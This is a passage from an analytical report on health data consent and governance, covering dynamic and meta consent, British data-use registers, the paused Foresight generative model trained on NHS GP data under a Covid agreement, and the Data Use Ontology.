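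*Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (van Gils-Schmidt, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025) reports similar views from interviews with 22 members and representatives of German patient organisations. Many at first approved of broad consent, but then described a different kind of consent, with shorter time limits, news about studies and a clear research aim. One representative wanted a "revolving consent" that patients would renew every five years. The interviewees were experienced and engaged, and many had rare diseases, so their views may not be typical.

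### Fatigue, exclusion and cost

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm worry more about what they call routinisation than about annoyance. Someone who faces constant requests starts to accept or refuse out of habit, and her consent then no longer protects her from uses she would mind. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) gives this as a reason to ask less often. CTRL offers a small hint that they are right, because its users spent less time on the first page, on average, than the video on that page lasts. Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that CHRIS respects people's preferences about how and how often it contacts them. That answers the complaint about too many messages, but a person who chooses fewer messages also learns of fewer uses.

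Websites can also exclude people. In South Tyrol, 60% of the population used the internet in 2010 and 79% in 2018, and the oldest people were the least familiar with it. CHRIS therefore kept paper materials, a telephone line and help at the study centre. The Australian evaluation found no difference in age or education between CTRL's users and other patients in the study. This is only partly reassuring, because everyone compared had already joined a research project and the team had no reliable data on ethnicity.

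Excluding participants is a scientific problem as well as a question of fairness. UK Biobank invited about nine million people, and the small share who joined were healthier and better educated than the population (Grech and Pace, 2026, *The European Health Data Space and biobanking in Europe*). If researchers could use only the records of participants who also answer later requests, this second round of selection would probably skew the sample further in the same direction.

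The expense and work involved are harder to judge. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research*, a working group on brain organoids (clusters of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells) declined to recommend dynamic consent for wide use. It cited the expense, the disruption when donors withdraw samples, and weak evidence of benefit. It also predicted that researchers would choose cell lines without such conditions. However, CTRL took 12 months from start to launch, its code is free, and a later project for up to 10,000 couples built on it. CHRIS saved staff time by replacing a 20-minute explanation with a film and a five-minute talk. These savings are in building the site and recruiting people, but a study with thousands of individual settings still has to apply them to every release.

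Some philosophers object to dynamic consent in principle. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan and co-authors, 2019) identifies an unstated assumption behind it, that more choice and control are ethically better. Sheehan also defended broad consent as informed. Critics fear that individual choices will weaken the bodies meant to decide which research serves the public. Mascalzoni and colleagues call this a misconception, because participants in CHRIS choose only within limits that its governance sets. Their description is accurate, but it also means that much of CHRIS is broad consent with a few options that participants can change.

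### Asking less often

A preference profile can reduce requests by storing standing answers that staff or software apply to each new project. CTRL's choices about organisations and research types work this way. Meta consent also lets people decide which uses should require a new request.

Ploug and Holm tested meta consent with a phone app in Denmark. They invited a representative sample of 1,000 adults, of whom 188 had no suitable phone or tablet and 221 completed the task, half of them within about four and a half minutes. For public research, 45% gave permanent consent and 30% wanted to be asked every time. For private commercial research, the figures were 15% and 62%. Very few refused outright. The respondents were somewhat better educated than other Danes. Their choices had no effect on their data, so they never had to deal with the requests they had asked for.

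The people who ignored the invitation would need a default setting, which would matter more the fewer people replied. *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data* reports that participants in eight focus groups in Quebec supported meta consent, and that one of their conditions was a default that society finds acceptable.

van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues propose "dynamic broad consent" instead. A patient gives broad consent once. An app then tells her regularly about finished and planned studies that use her data, and she can withdraw from all of them or from a single one. Her earlier yes stands unless she acts, so researchers do not have to wait for an answer. The proposal fits what is known about participants, who often want notice and seldom change anything. It works only if the notice about a planned study arrives before the data do, and if the custodian can still remove one person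 from one project.

### Counting the requests

Suppose a health study has 500,000 participants and approves 300 new uses a year, which is close to UK Biobank's average pace up to 2024. Asking every participant about every use would mean 150 million requests a year, or nearly six a week for each person. At one minute per request, each participant would spend five hours a year answering them.

Suppose also that 20% of people answer any given request, a rate between CTRL's enrolment rate and the Danish app's completion rate, and that 90% of those who answer say yes. For each use, 90,000 people agree, 10,000 refuse and 400,000 don't answer. The researchers then have 90,000 records if silence counts as refusal, or 490,000 if it counts as consent.

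The smaller number of participants would make rare diseases harder to study. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, the full study contains about 50 patients with it, but only about nine would remain if silence meant no. Results would also be harder to check. If a different random set of people answered each time, two studies would have only about 16,000 participants in common. Haas and colleagues raise the related concern that datasets that keep changing may undermine the findings drawn from them.

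Fatigue has opposite effects under the two rules. If the response rate falls to 5%, silence-means-no leaves 22,500 records, and the loss is obvious. Silence-means-yes leaves 497,500, more than before, because tired participants have stopped objecting. A custodian that counted only refusals would wrongly conclude that participants had grown happier.

Suppose 200 of the 300 uses are public research, 100 are commercial, and participants share the preferences of the Danish respondents. Under meta consent, those who want to be asked every time would still receive about 61 million requests a year between them, two fifths of the original number. Dynamic broad consent with a digest every three months would cut the total to two million messages a year, none of which needs a reply. However, each digest would list 75 studies, and a participant who cares about one of them would have to find it.

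If a training set contains text from 50 million people and also has 300 new uses a year, such as training runs, fine-tuned versions and licences to other companies, the developer would have to send 15 billion requests a year. Software can send that many, but the developer needs the contributors' addresses. A woman who wrote about her diabetes medicine on a patient forum may have used a nickname, and a company that copied the page has no obvious way to reach her. The last row of the table therefore assumes that the developer can contact one contributor in ten.

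| Case | Requests a year | People left per use if silence means no | People left per use if silence means yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health study, 20% answer | 150 million | 90,000 | 490,000 |
| Health study, 5% answer | 150 million | 22,500 | 497,500 |
| Training set, everyone reachable, 20% answer | 15 billion | 9 million | 49 million |
| Training set, one in ten reachable, 20% of those answer | 1.5 billion | 900,000 | 49.9 million |

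In the last case, treating silence as refusal would remove 98% of the contributors. The share of text lost could be higher or lower, since some people write far more than others. Treating silence as consent would keep nearly everyone, including 45 million people who never received the question.

Silence also means different things in the two settings. A participant in a health study who ignores a digest has at least signed a consent form, and dynamic broad consent treats that consent as still in force. The woman on the forum signed nothing for the developer, so treating her silence as a yes would amount to an opt-out that she had probably never heard of. If she did hear of it and refused, the developer could leave her post out of the next training run, but that would not change the weights it had already trained.

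## Public registers of data use in British health research

A data-use register, published by the organisation that holds the data (the data custodian), lets patients find out who uses their data even if they never answered a consent request. An entry normally gives the type of data, the purpose, the date of approval and the name of the user, according to the UK Health Data Research Alliance's *Improving transparency in the use of health data for research* (2022).

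A data-use register lists who received a dataset and why. It differs from a consent record, which holds one person's choices and is private, and from an internal log, which tracks activity on a computer system, such as who opened a file and when. A catalogue is public, but it describes the datasets that exist. For example, NHS England's *Data set catalogue* includes a registry of people who have had breast implants, so researchers know they could ask for it. Public summaries of AI training data are closer to a catalogue than to a register.

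### The NHS register

NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's national data systems in England, launched its Data Uses Register on 26 July 2021. It already published details of the data it released, but according to NHS Digital (2021), the new interactive tool made it easier to see which organisations had access, for what purposes and with what expected benefits. Public bodies, charities and companies could all apply for data, but not to use it for insurance, marketing, market research or advertising.

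NHS England absorbed NHS Digital in February 2023 and now updates the register every month. Each entry covers one data sharing agreement, the contract that sets out what a recipient may do with the data. NHS England's *Data Uses Registers* lists what readers can look up:

- the start and end dates, and the organisations that control the data
- the purpose, and whether it is commercial
- the datasets and the legal basis
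- whether NHS England first removed the records of patients who had opted out
- whether the recipient may pass the data on
- which files NHS England sent, and when

Since the merger, the main register has left out data that NHS England shares internally, which appear in a separate record. Separate lists also cover disease registries, some Covid data and a research database that NHS England controls jointly with the Office for National Statistics. A patient who wants to know every use of her records would have to check several of these lists.

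One agreement can also cover many projects. When researchers trained a generative model on pandemic GP data under an existing Covid research agreement, the model had no register entry of its own.

### The Alliance's standard

Other British custodians each had their own format, or no register at all. The UK Health Data Research Alliance is a group of custodians convened by Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), a national research institute. It consulted on a common standard in a green paper in July 2021 and published the final version in a white paper the following January. The white paper makes five recommendations:

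1. Every custodian should publish and promote a register of approved uses.
2. Entries should appear in near real time, drawn directly from the access request. Until custodians can manage that, their registers should be no more than three months behind approvals.
3. Custodians should publish the register in one form that people can read and another that software can process.
4. Registers should use the same fields, organised by the Five Safes framework.
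5. Researchers, custodians and funders should add links to findings as these become available.

At a minimum, a register covers research by outside organisations, though the Alliance encourages custodians to list every use of individual records beyond patients' own care. A custodian may delay an entry or keep it private in exceptional cases, such as access under a non-disclosure agreement. The custodian should then disclose the number and type of organisations affected, and ask lay representatives whether the delay is reasonable.

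The Five Safes is a way of assessing access to sensitive data under five headings: people, projects, data, settings and outputs. The Alliance uses these headings to sort 33 recommended fields, seven of which are the minimum.

| Minimum field | Heading | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Lead applicant organisation | People | Who signed the contract for the data |
| Project title | Projects | Whether a published paper matches an approved project |
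| Lay summary | Projects | Whether the purpose fits what the custodian told patients |
| Public benefit statement | Projects | Whether later results live up to what the applicant promised |
| Latest approval date | Projects | Whether approval came before the work, and how late the entry appeared |
| Dataset names | Data | Whether the project used a dataset that includes her |
| Access type | Settings | Whether the recipient got a copy or worked in a secure data environment |

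None of the seven fields comes under outputs. The full standard has two output fields, one for links to findings and one for how researchers manage any new dataset they create by linking others. As custodians usually apply the Five Safes, "safe outputs" means that somebody checks results for personal data before they leave the system. UK Biobank lacked that check when people exported participants' records from its platform, and a register that followed the full standard would not have shown that it was missing.

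The standard's minimum also omits some of the most contentious facts, including the legal basis, the project's funders, permission to pass the data on, and whether the custodian applied opt-outs. A register can therefore meet the minimum without disclosing that a company paid for a university's study, or that the data include patients who had objected. Even the full standard has no separate field for commercial purpose, although the NHS register does.

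The Alliance reports that 93% of the 60 people who answered its survey supported the recommendations. The respondents chose to take part in a consultation on transparency, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public wants.

### One entry, from request to results

A researcher at the University of Roehampton in London wanted to know whether labour differs between ethnic groups. Doctors and midwives learn what counts as normal labour from studies of largely white women. She suspected that other women might therefore undergo unnecessary interventions, which carry risks.

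An ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion on 29 March 2021, according to the Health Research Authority's page *Ethnic diversity in childbirth in London*. The page also gives the number of the university's application to NHS Digital, so an outsider can match the ethics approval to the register entry.

The university also needed permission from NHS Digital. Under the current procedure, which NHS England's *Data Access Request Service (DARS)* describes, staff first assess the request and estimate the charges. The organisation must sign a framework contract covering all its dealings with NHS data, then a separate agreement for each request. Details from the signed agreement go into the register, according to NHS England's *Information for customers with a Data Sharing Agreement (DSA)*.

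The Roehampton entry is easiest to read in the *NHS Digital Data Release Register*, a copy reformatted by the campaign group medConfidential. The entry lists the university as the only organisation in control of the data. The researcher asked for records of women who gave birth at 11 London hospitals between 2015 and 2019, an estimated 200,000 people, linked to records of hospital admissions and deaths. NHS Digital would calculate the length of labour itself to avoid giving her the exact time of each birth.

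The legal basis is a section of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, together with the GDPR's provisions on public-interest tasks and research. It does not include the women's consent. The purpose is academic rather than commercial, and the university may not pass the data on.

Opt-outs did not apply, on the ground that the release contained no confidential data. NHS Digital would replace the women's identities with codes and withhold the key. However, one field in the entry lists the data as both "anonymised" and "identifiable", while the text calls them pseudonymised. A reader cannot tell from these labels how easily someone could identify a woman in the dataset, although the decision to ignore opt-outs depended on that kind of judgement.

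The entry refers to NHS Digital's *IGARD Minutes* (2021), from a meeting on 29 July, for the access committee's review. The committee's successor, the Advisory Group for Data, advises on requests, and NHS England decides them. The group also publishes minutes. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records how members questioned a pelvic floor surgery study's request for codes identifying individual consultants and data on whether patients were legally detained. They wanted these fields clearly justified or removed. No participant had withdrawn from another study, on the inherited condition Lynch syndrome, and the group suggested that unclear withdrawal instructions might be part of the reason. Outsiders need the minutes as well as the register to learn what concerned the reviewers.

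The outputs planned in the entry are journal articles, pieces for general readers and a report to a parliamentary group on maternity later in 2022. But the university did not receive the data until April and May 2023, after NHS England had taken over from NHS Digital. This was about halfway through the agreement and two years after the ethics opinion, and the date planned for the report had already passed. The entry describes the study as new, with no benefits achieved to report. It has no link to findings, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the study was finished.

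### The quality of registers and their adoption

*Analysis of Data Use Registers published by health data custodians*, by Karrar, Khan and colleagues at HDR UK, provides the best evidence on British registers as a group. In May 2021 the researchers searched the websites of 53 custodians, 46 of them members of the Alliance. They found registers for 22 of the members and six of the seven others, then checked these 28 registers for 30 kinds of information.

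Lay summaries were the most common item, present in 85% of registers. The researchers counted any non-technical summary without judging its quality, and many still contained scientific language. Applicants' names appeared in 79% of registers and their organisations in 68%. Fewer than half named the datasets, and only a third described the public benefit. Only two custodians gave the legal basis or stated whether they had applied opt-outs. Some may have left out the legal basis because sharing anonymised data does not always require a legal justification.

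Visitors often could not tell how current a register was. Nineteen gave neither an update schedule nor the date of the last entry. Custodians updated three of the other nine daily, one weekly, three monthly and two quarterly. The researchers could easily find 20 of the registers from the custodian's homepage. Only 12 had a search function, and seven let visitors download the full contents.

These figures probably make British custodians as a whole look more transparent than they are. Most custodians in the sample belonged to an alliance that names transparency as a founding principle, yet the researchers found no register for more than half of its members. They may, however, have missed some registers that were hard to locate.

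Adoption has grown since then, though the evidence consists mostly of examples. HDR UK built a shared register on its Gateway, a website where researchers look for health datasets, so that custodians did not have to build their own. Karrar (2022) reported in *How can we support adoption of the data use register standard?* that the register held entries from 13 custodians by April 2022. HDR UK planned to ask custodians for their data uses and report the results to the Alliance's board every quarter. Discover-NOW, a data hub in north-west London, had by then extended its list from Covid projects to all the projects its access committee approved.

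In 2021, the SAIL Databank in Wales published its projects as a PDF. By 2024 it had a dedicated register page, which Understanding Patient Data's *Secure Data Environments Survey* (2024) links to. Imperial College London's *List of Approved iCARE Projects* gives lay summaries of research on local hospital data. These are improvements, but they don't show how many of the custodians without a register in 2021 have since started one, or whether the new entries are accurate and up to date.

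### Approved uses and actual uses

A register entry describes what a custodian approved. NHS England relies on audits, annual reviews and recipients' own reports to find out what recipients do with the data. NHS England's *Data sharing audits* explains that auditors check whether organisations use data for the agreed purposes, and NHS England publishes the final audit reports. Recipients of data files must delete them when an agreement ends and complete a certificate of destruction. None of the Alliance's 33 fields records an audit result or confirms a deletion.

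medConfidential argues that a custodian cannot know what recipients do with data outside a good secure environment. It found that Imperial College London had received several files from the same dataset in the same month, some with opt-outs applied and some without. The patient codes were consistent between datasets, so anyone who compared the files could have worked out which patients had opted out. medConfidential does not claim that anybody did. But it could spot the risk only because the register lists individual files, which the Alliance's minimum fields would not have revealed.

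Sometimes even the recipient of data doesn't know exactly what it has received. Moorfields Eye Hospital and University College London were using machine learning to look for signs of dementia in images of the retina. In May 2025, minutes from NHS England recorded that the applicant had not known that NHS England was filtering the data before sending them, and worried that this might have biased the results. The advisory group asked whether the team needed to redo any of its earlier research. It also could not find the privacy notices the project was supposed to publish. An accurate copy of the agreement in the register would not have alerted patients, or apparently the researchers, to the filtering.

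Delays in publishing entries limit what patients can do with the information. NHS England adds an entry only after both sides have signed the agreement, and the Alliance tolerates a lag of up to three months, by which time the recipient may already have the data. In the Roehampton case, about six months passed between the start of the agreement and the first release, long enough for patients to learn of the agreement from a monthly register. But a woman who read the entry and opted out would still have been in the dataset, because opt-outs did not apply to it.

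Few patients are likely to read registers. The Roehampton entry is thousands of words long, and most of it covers the study's justification and methods. The Alliance's public contributors stressed that custodians would have to promote their registers, and the Alliance accepted that people without internet access could miss them. Some organisations help people find the relevant entry. Our Future Health's *Linked health records data*, a guide to a large British cohort study, tells readers to search for the study by name in the NHS register.

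Campaigners and journalists can use a register on behalf of patients who never open it. medConfidential used the NHS register to count how often opt-outs applied across 2,128 data releases, as of August 2026. NHS England had not applied opt-outs to 1,551 of them (73%) because it considered the releases to contain no confidential data, the same reason as in the Roehampton entry. Only 125 were marked simply "Yes". medConfidential's headline figure is that NHS England respected opt-outs in 27% of releases, but this appears to include 219 releases under a legal exemption from consent and 134 for which patients had consented. By either count, opting out keeps a patient's records out of far fewer releases than the patient might expect.

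## Foresight: a generative model trained under a Covid research agreement

Foresight is a generative model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it on pseudonymised records of about 57 million people in England. The records included GP data that the health service had collected for Covid research. The researchers got access through a 2020 agreement that did not mention the model. NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025, about three weeks after its public announcement, because GPs' representatives objected, and the project has not resumed.

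### Predicting the next medical event

The project grew out of an earlier model of the same name, trained on hospital records. *Foresight* (2022) describes that model, which forecasts medical concepts one after another for as many steps as the user wants, so in theory it could simulate the rest of a patient's life. The team tested it on records from physical and mental health hospitals, and five clinicians tried it on simulated patients. HDR UK was among the funders.

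Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the researchers used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, for the national version of Foresight. Meta had no access to patients' data. Foresight learned to predict the next event in a patient's record rather than the next word in a text.

Suppose a man's record contains a diagnosis of high blood pressure, a prescription, a Covid vaccination and a hospital stay with Covid, in that order. The model gives a probability to each possible next event, such as a heart attack or a diagnosis of diabetes. Software can pick one of these events, add it to the record and have the model predict again. After many such runs, researchers can count how often a heart attack appears.

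The training took place in NHS England's secure data environment. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes the aim as helping clinicians, planners and policymakers predict health outcomes after the pandemic.

### The pandemic GP dataset

Ali (2026) explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* that each GP practice in England is the data controller for its patients' records, meaning it decides how to share them. A national body that wants these records needs a legal power to collect them and, in practice, GPs' cooperation.

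Under the COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020, NHS Digital began collecting a dataset called GP Data for Pandemic Planning and Research. According to medConfidential's complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the dataset holds the full coded history of every patient in England, except those who had told their GP practice not to share their records. Coded history means diagnoses, prescriptions and other events entered as standard codes, without the doctor's free-text notes. The collection was still running in July 2025.

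Unlike UK Biobank's volunteers, these patients were not asked for consent. Permission came from the directions and from agreements between organisations, and the national opt-out did not apply to Covid uses, which medConfidential accepts was legitimate in an emergency. In return, researchers could use the data only for Covid-related purposes. With no consent terms in place, this restriction was the main limit on what they could do with the records.

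### One agreement, 71 projects

An umbrella agreement is one data-sharing agreement under which researchers run many separate projects. Foresight was trained under umbrella agreement NIC-381078-Y9C5K. HDR UK applied for it through its British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, and the agreement names 16 universities as data controllers, including UCL and King's. It began as a programme on cardiovascular disease and Covid, but by 2025 its title covered "health conditions" in general and their relation to Covid.

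The health minister Baroness Merron explained the approval process in two written answers to the House of Lords. In her answer of 30 June 2025, *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), she listed eight dates between June 2020 and November 2022 on which NHS Digital's independent advisory group had reviewed the agreement. A Professional Advisory Group, which includes representatives of GPs, had also advised on it in June 2020 and July 2021. But neither the independent group nor its successor, the Advisory Group for Data, had reviewed any of the individual projects.

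Those projects went to the consortium's own Approvals and Oversight Board. According to the earlier answer, *NHS: Databases* (Merron, 2025), each project needed approval from both the NHS representative on the board and the board as a whole. The consortium had to keep a list of projects and report to the NHS every quarter. Its rules, which medConfidential quotes, put the average time from proposal to decision at one month. They also required the Data Science Centre to publish each approved project's title and a plain English summary on its website.

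This arrangement made sense in 2020. The first project on the list was a study of whether common blood pressure drugs affected Covid outcomes, and doctors needed the answer quickly. A committee that had already examined the data and the general purpose would have had little to add about each such study.

Projects were still being added to the agreement after the emergency had passed. Merron's list, from an April 2025 report, contains 71 projects, of which nine were complete, 61 were live and one was on hold. All but four titles mention Covid, the virus or the pandemic, but the subjects range from fatty liver disease to waiting times for surgery. Foresight is listed as project CCU078, between a study of heart attacks in cancer patients and a study of children's diagnoses after infection. Its full title is "Foresight: a generative artificial intelligence model of patient trajectories across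 the COVID-19 pandemic".

NHS England's data-use register had one entry for all of this. It listed 49 linked datasets and was marked "sub-licensing: no". Sub-licensing usually means passing data to an outside organisation, and UCL and King's were already parties to the agreement, so medConfidential probably goes too far in reading those words as an assurance that no project could bypass the normal NHS process. But an outsider could not have learned from the entry that a consortium was approving dozens of projects, or that one of them was training a generative model.

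The Data Science Centre listed the projects on its website, so they were not secret. But to find them, a patient would have had to know that the centre existed and that it held the information missing from the NHS register. HDR UK had convened the group that wrote the British standard for data-use registers, and medConfidential asks why HDR UK didn't apply that standard to its own projects.

### The announcement and the pause

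News coverage in May 2025 presented Foresight as a tool for preventive medicine. The press release, as medConfidential quotes it, promised predictions of hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses across England, and two cabinet ministers gave supportive quotes. NHS England updated its Advisory Group for Data on 15 May, after the announcement.

David Wrigley of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, said in Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) that GPs' representatives had not known about this use of GP data, and that it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct process. Pulse Today's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* also reports that neither the BMA nor the Royal College of General Practitioners had been aware of it. The two bodies raised the matter through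 their joint committee on GP computing, which asked NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the ICO.

NHS England agreed to the pause, and its data protection officer began a review. According to minutes NHS England published of a meeting on 5 June, it had already told the research team not to start any new projects under the agreement. The consortium was reviewing a final set of projects, which NHS England would now bring to the advisory group.

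The group considered eight projects on 12 June and supported four. It backed a study of atrial fibrillation patients before and after the pandemic but rejected one on dental visits to emergency departments, because Covid was not "sufficiently central". It found a project on the last year of life too broad. Members often disagreed, and three of the four rejected projects each had a minority of two in favour. None of the eight documents made clear which datasets the researchers would use, according to the minutes from NHS England.

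medConfidential's complaint describes this as a majority of projects failing, and claims that HDR UK had already approved all eight. The minutes show an even split, and the minutes of the week before describe the projects as still in review. Even so, a failure rate of half is high for proposals that had reached the last stage of the consortium's process. The researchers later revised the proposals. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes the group's subsequent advice that NHS England carefully review any future changes to the eight, to keep them within the Covid directions.

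### Was Foresight Covid research?

NHS England and the researchers have a reasonable case. The project followed the route set out in the agreement, and if the board followed its rules, an NHS representative approved it. The data never left the secure environment. The project's title refers to the pandemic, which plausibly affected almost every patient's health through infection, vaccination or cancelled appointments. In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. In a passage quoted by medConfidential, they describe generating predictions for "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes" and beginning to measure their accuracy.

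Critics reply that "indirect" outcomes could include nearly anything. A model that learns from whole medical histories to predict any kind of next event is a general tool, even if researchers test it first on Covid. medConfidential also points to the publicity, which barely mentioned a Covid restriction, and alleges that web pages were quickly edited to mention one after the objections. It dates the start of the project to 2023, when the emergency rules were winding down.

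The Advisory Group for Data never reviewed Foresight, but its decisions on the eight other projects suggest how it might have ruled. Foresight resembles the projects the group rejected, which added Covid to a wider purpose. However, the group supported a project on stroke and dementia that aimed to improve prediction models, but wanted the focus kept on Covid. It would probably have asked for Foresight to be limited to named Covid outcomes, and might have approved it in that form. The project described in the press release would have been much harder to approve.

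A purpose restriction is difficult to apply to a model because the model can be trained for one purpose and used for another. The researchers could have trained Foresight to study the pandemic, and the NHS could then have used the same weights to plan cancer services. The Covid restriction clearly covered the training, but it would have covered the later use only if somebody treated the model as still subject to it. The advisory group raised a related concern on 12 June. It wanted the universities to state in each application whether a project would create a model, and it wanted to know what the model's outputs were used for after the project ended.

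### Were the records personal data?

The two sides also disagreed about what kind of data the researchers had used. The press release described personal information as "stripped away". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, called the data "anonymised". Barrie (2025) wrote in *AI to forecast health interventions based on nationwide NHS data* that nobody could link such data back to an individual.

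medConfidential argues that they were pseudonymised and therefore still personal. NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code, but every other field stayed as it was, and the code linked all of a patient's events together. Its example is a woman who has given birth three times. The dataset would not contain her children's dates of birth as such, but it would contain the dates of her maternity care.

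A rough calculation supports the example. Suppose 1,600 women give birth on a given day, and their next births are spread evenly over the following 1,500 days. On average, each mother would share both dates with only about one other woman, and the date of a third birth would almost always distinguish them. Anyone who knew the three birthdays could find the mother's record, including any diagnosis of depression or a sexually transmitted infection. That person would need to be inside the secure environment and willing to break its rules, so the practical risk was much lower than with a file on a laptop, but these protections do not make the records anonymous.

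According to medConfidential, NHS England's position in 2025 was that this kind of processing involved no personal data. NHS England's register described many releases as "Anonymised - ICO Code Compliant". This label refers to a 2012 code of practice, written for a data protection law that Britain has since replaced. Current ICO guidance treats pseudonymised data as personal. In June 2025 an independent member of NHS England's advisory group noted that a different application's reference to the ICO code needed updating.

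medConfidential has the better of this argument, at least as far as NHS England is concerned, since it replaced the identifiers itself and could presumably trace the codes back. In medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the group reports that HDR UK, the preprint's authors, the health department and the ICO all now agree that the data were personal.

This doesn't in itself make the training unlawful, since purpose limitation has an exception for research. It does mean that people had rights over the data, including a right to know about the use, and that somebody had to be responsible for respecting them. Whether the model contains personal data is a separate question. medConfidential complains that the project had no plan for proving that the model, a file of several gigabytes, had not memorised parts of patients' records.

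### What the regulator found

Little about the official investigations is public. NHS England gave its advisory group a spoken update in a confidential session in August 2025, and the minutes do not record what it said. When somebody then asked the ICO for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, the regulator released only part of it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

The only detailed account of the outcome comes from medConfidential, a party to the dispute. It reports that the ICO found that NHS England was the data controller and HDR UK was not, which ended the complaint against HDR UK. The ICO also reportedly found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules. On the central question of whether Foresight was a Covid project, the ICO apparently accepted that it was because NHS England had accepted HDR UK's assurance. If this account is right, the ICO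 never independently checked the project's purpose.

medConfidential believes the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO. The paper asks people who want access to the data to contact an HDR UK address first, and credits a senior HDR UK figure with having "coordinated approvals". This is suggestive but not conclusive. An organisation can receive applications and organise a committee without having the final decision, and Merron's description gives the NHS representative a veto.

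The dispute does show that responsibility was unclear. The agreement named 16 universities as data controllers, the ICO reportedly named NHS England, and medConfidential named HDR UK. A patient who wanted to object in 2024 would have had trouble finding out whom to write to.

According to the preprint passage that medConfidential quotes, the researchers had trained several versions of the model by the time of the pause, one on the full dataset. They had not yet asked to export any results, so nobody had checked any for release. medConfidential asks what evidence supported the claims in the press release. Most of those claims were about what the model could do in future, which needs less evidence, but NHS England went further in its case study, stating that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which no published result supported at the time.

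Also in 2026, according to medConfidential, a new direction authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP dataset. That may make it easier to approve future projects like Foresight, but it does not affect whether the 2020 permission covered the training already done.

### Which checks failed

| Step | Check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting GP records, from 2020 | Use for Covid-related purposes only | Advisers later disagreed about how central Covid had to be |
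| Approving the umbrella agreement, 2020–2022 | Review by the independent group and by GPs' representatives | Both reviewed the agreement, but no individual projects |
| Approving Foresight, apparently in 2023 | Agreement of the consortium's board and its NHS representative | No known public record of their reasons, and nobody consulted GPs' representatives |
| Amending the agreement, February 2024 | Notice to the Advisory Group for Data | medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes |
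| Reporting every quarter | A list of projects sent to the NHS | The list did not lead to a register entry or a warning to GPs |
| Publishing the use | NHS England's data-use register | One entry for the whole agreement |
| Exporting results | Checks on anything leaving the secure environment | The researchers had not requested any exports |

The most important failure came when the board approved the project. It used the same procedure for a generative model trained on nearly the whole population as for a study of one heart drug. According to Merron, NHS England knew about the project, because its representative had to agree to every project and it received regular lists. NHS England promised on its website that GPs' representatives would review applications that used GP data. The GPs' representatives had reviewed the umbrella agreement, but apparently nothing in the process required anyone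 to consult them again when a project differed in kind from the ones they had discussed.

The secure environment worked better. The model stayed inside it, and in July 2025 medConfidential described the model as sitting in a locked folder under NHS England's control. NHS England could therefore stop the work by cutting off access, which UK Biobank could not do with the copies it had sent abroad. But medConfidential alleges that every project under the agreement could access all the data supplied for any of them. Nobody has confirmed this, though the vague lists of datasets in the eight later proposals make it more plausible.

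### What an entry for the model would have shown

NHS England could have published an entry for each project using information that the consortium already had.

| Field | Entry for the umbrella agreement | Entry for Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | HDR UK as applicant, 16 universities as controllers | UCL and King's as the teams doing the work |
| Purpose | Health conditions and Covid-19 | Training a generative model to predict patients' medical events |
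| Data | 49 linked datasets | The datasets used in training, including the pandemic GP data |
| Approval | The agreement and its amendments | The date of the board's decision, and whether GPs' representatives had advised |
| Product | None listed | A model built on Llama 2, kept in the secure environment |
| Status | The agreement in force | In training, then paused on 29 May 2025 |

The second and third rows would have mattered most, because together they would have shown GPs' representatives that a project was using their patients' records to train a generative model. If NHS England had published the entry when the project was approved, the representatives could have objected before the training, when a refusal would have kept the records out of the weights. By May 2025 the researchers had already trained the model, and a pause could only stop further work on it.

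A register entry would not have settled whether the purpose was acceptable. The project's title mentions the pandemic, and a short summary with the same emphasis might have reassured a reader who would have been alarmed by the press release. The entry would therefore also have needed to list the uses the researchers hoped the model would eventually have, such as planning services or identifying high-risk patients, so that readers could compare them with the Covid restriction.

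## Machine-readable permissions: the Data Use Ontology for genomic data

After the Foresight pause, NHS England's advisers had to read each new proposal and judge whether Covid was central enough to it. Genetic archives have to make similar judgements thousands of times, because every study they hold came with its own consent form. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards group, developed the Data Use Ontology (DUO) to make these judgements easier. DUO is a set of standard codes for the uses that a consent form permits. It is an ontology because it also records which terms fall under others, so software can infer that a study of melanoma is health research.

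GA4GH adopted DUO in January 2019. By February 2021 custodians had coded more than 200,000 datasets, according to Lawson, Cabili and colleagues (2021) in *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets*. This total overstates how widely DUO had been adopted, because about 203,900 of the datasets belonged to a Japanese biobank network that counts every sample as a dataset. The other custodians had together coded about 2,500. CTRL, the Australian consent platform, also bases its questions about reuse on DUO.

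### What the codes mean

A custodian gives each dataset a permission, which sets the kind of research allowed, and then any modifiers, which add limits or conditions. GA4GH's *Data Use Ontology* defines five permissions and 18 modifiers. These are the ones that matter most here:

| Code | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GRU, general research use | Permission | Any research purpose, including ancestry, social science and the development of algorithms |
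| HMB, health or medical or biomedical research | Permission | Health research, but not the study of ancestry |
| DS, disease specific research | Permission | Research related to a named disease |
| NCU, non-commercial use only | Modifier | Not-for-profit use only |
| NPU, not for profit organisation use only | Modifier | Not-for-profit organisations only |
| NMDS, no general methods research | Modifier | No research to develop methods, such as software or algorithms |
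| TS, time limit on use | Modifier | Use for a set number of months |
| IRB, ethics approval required | Modifier | The researcher must show local ethics approval |

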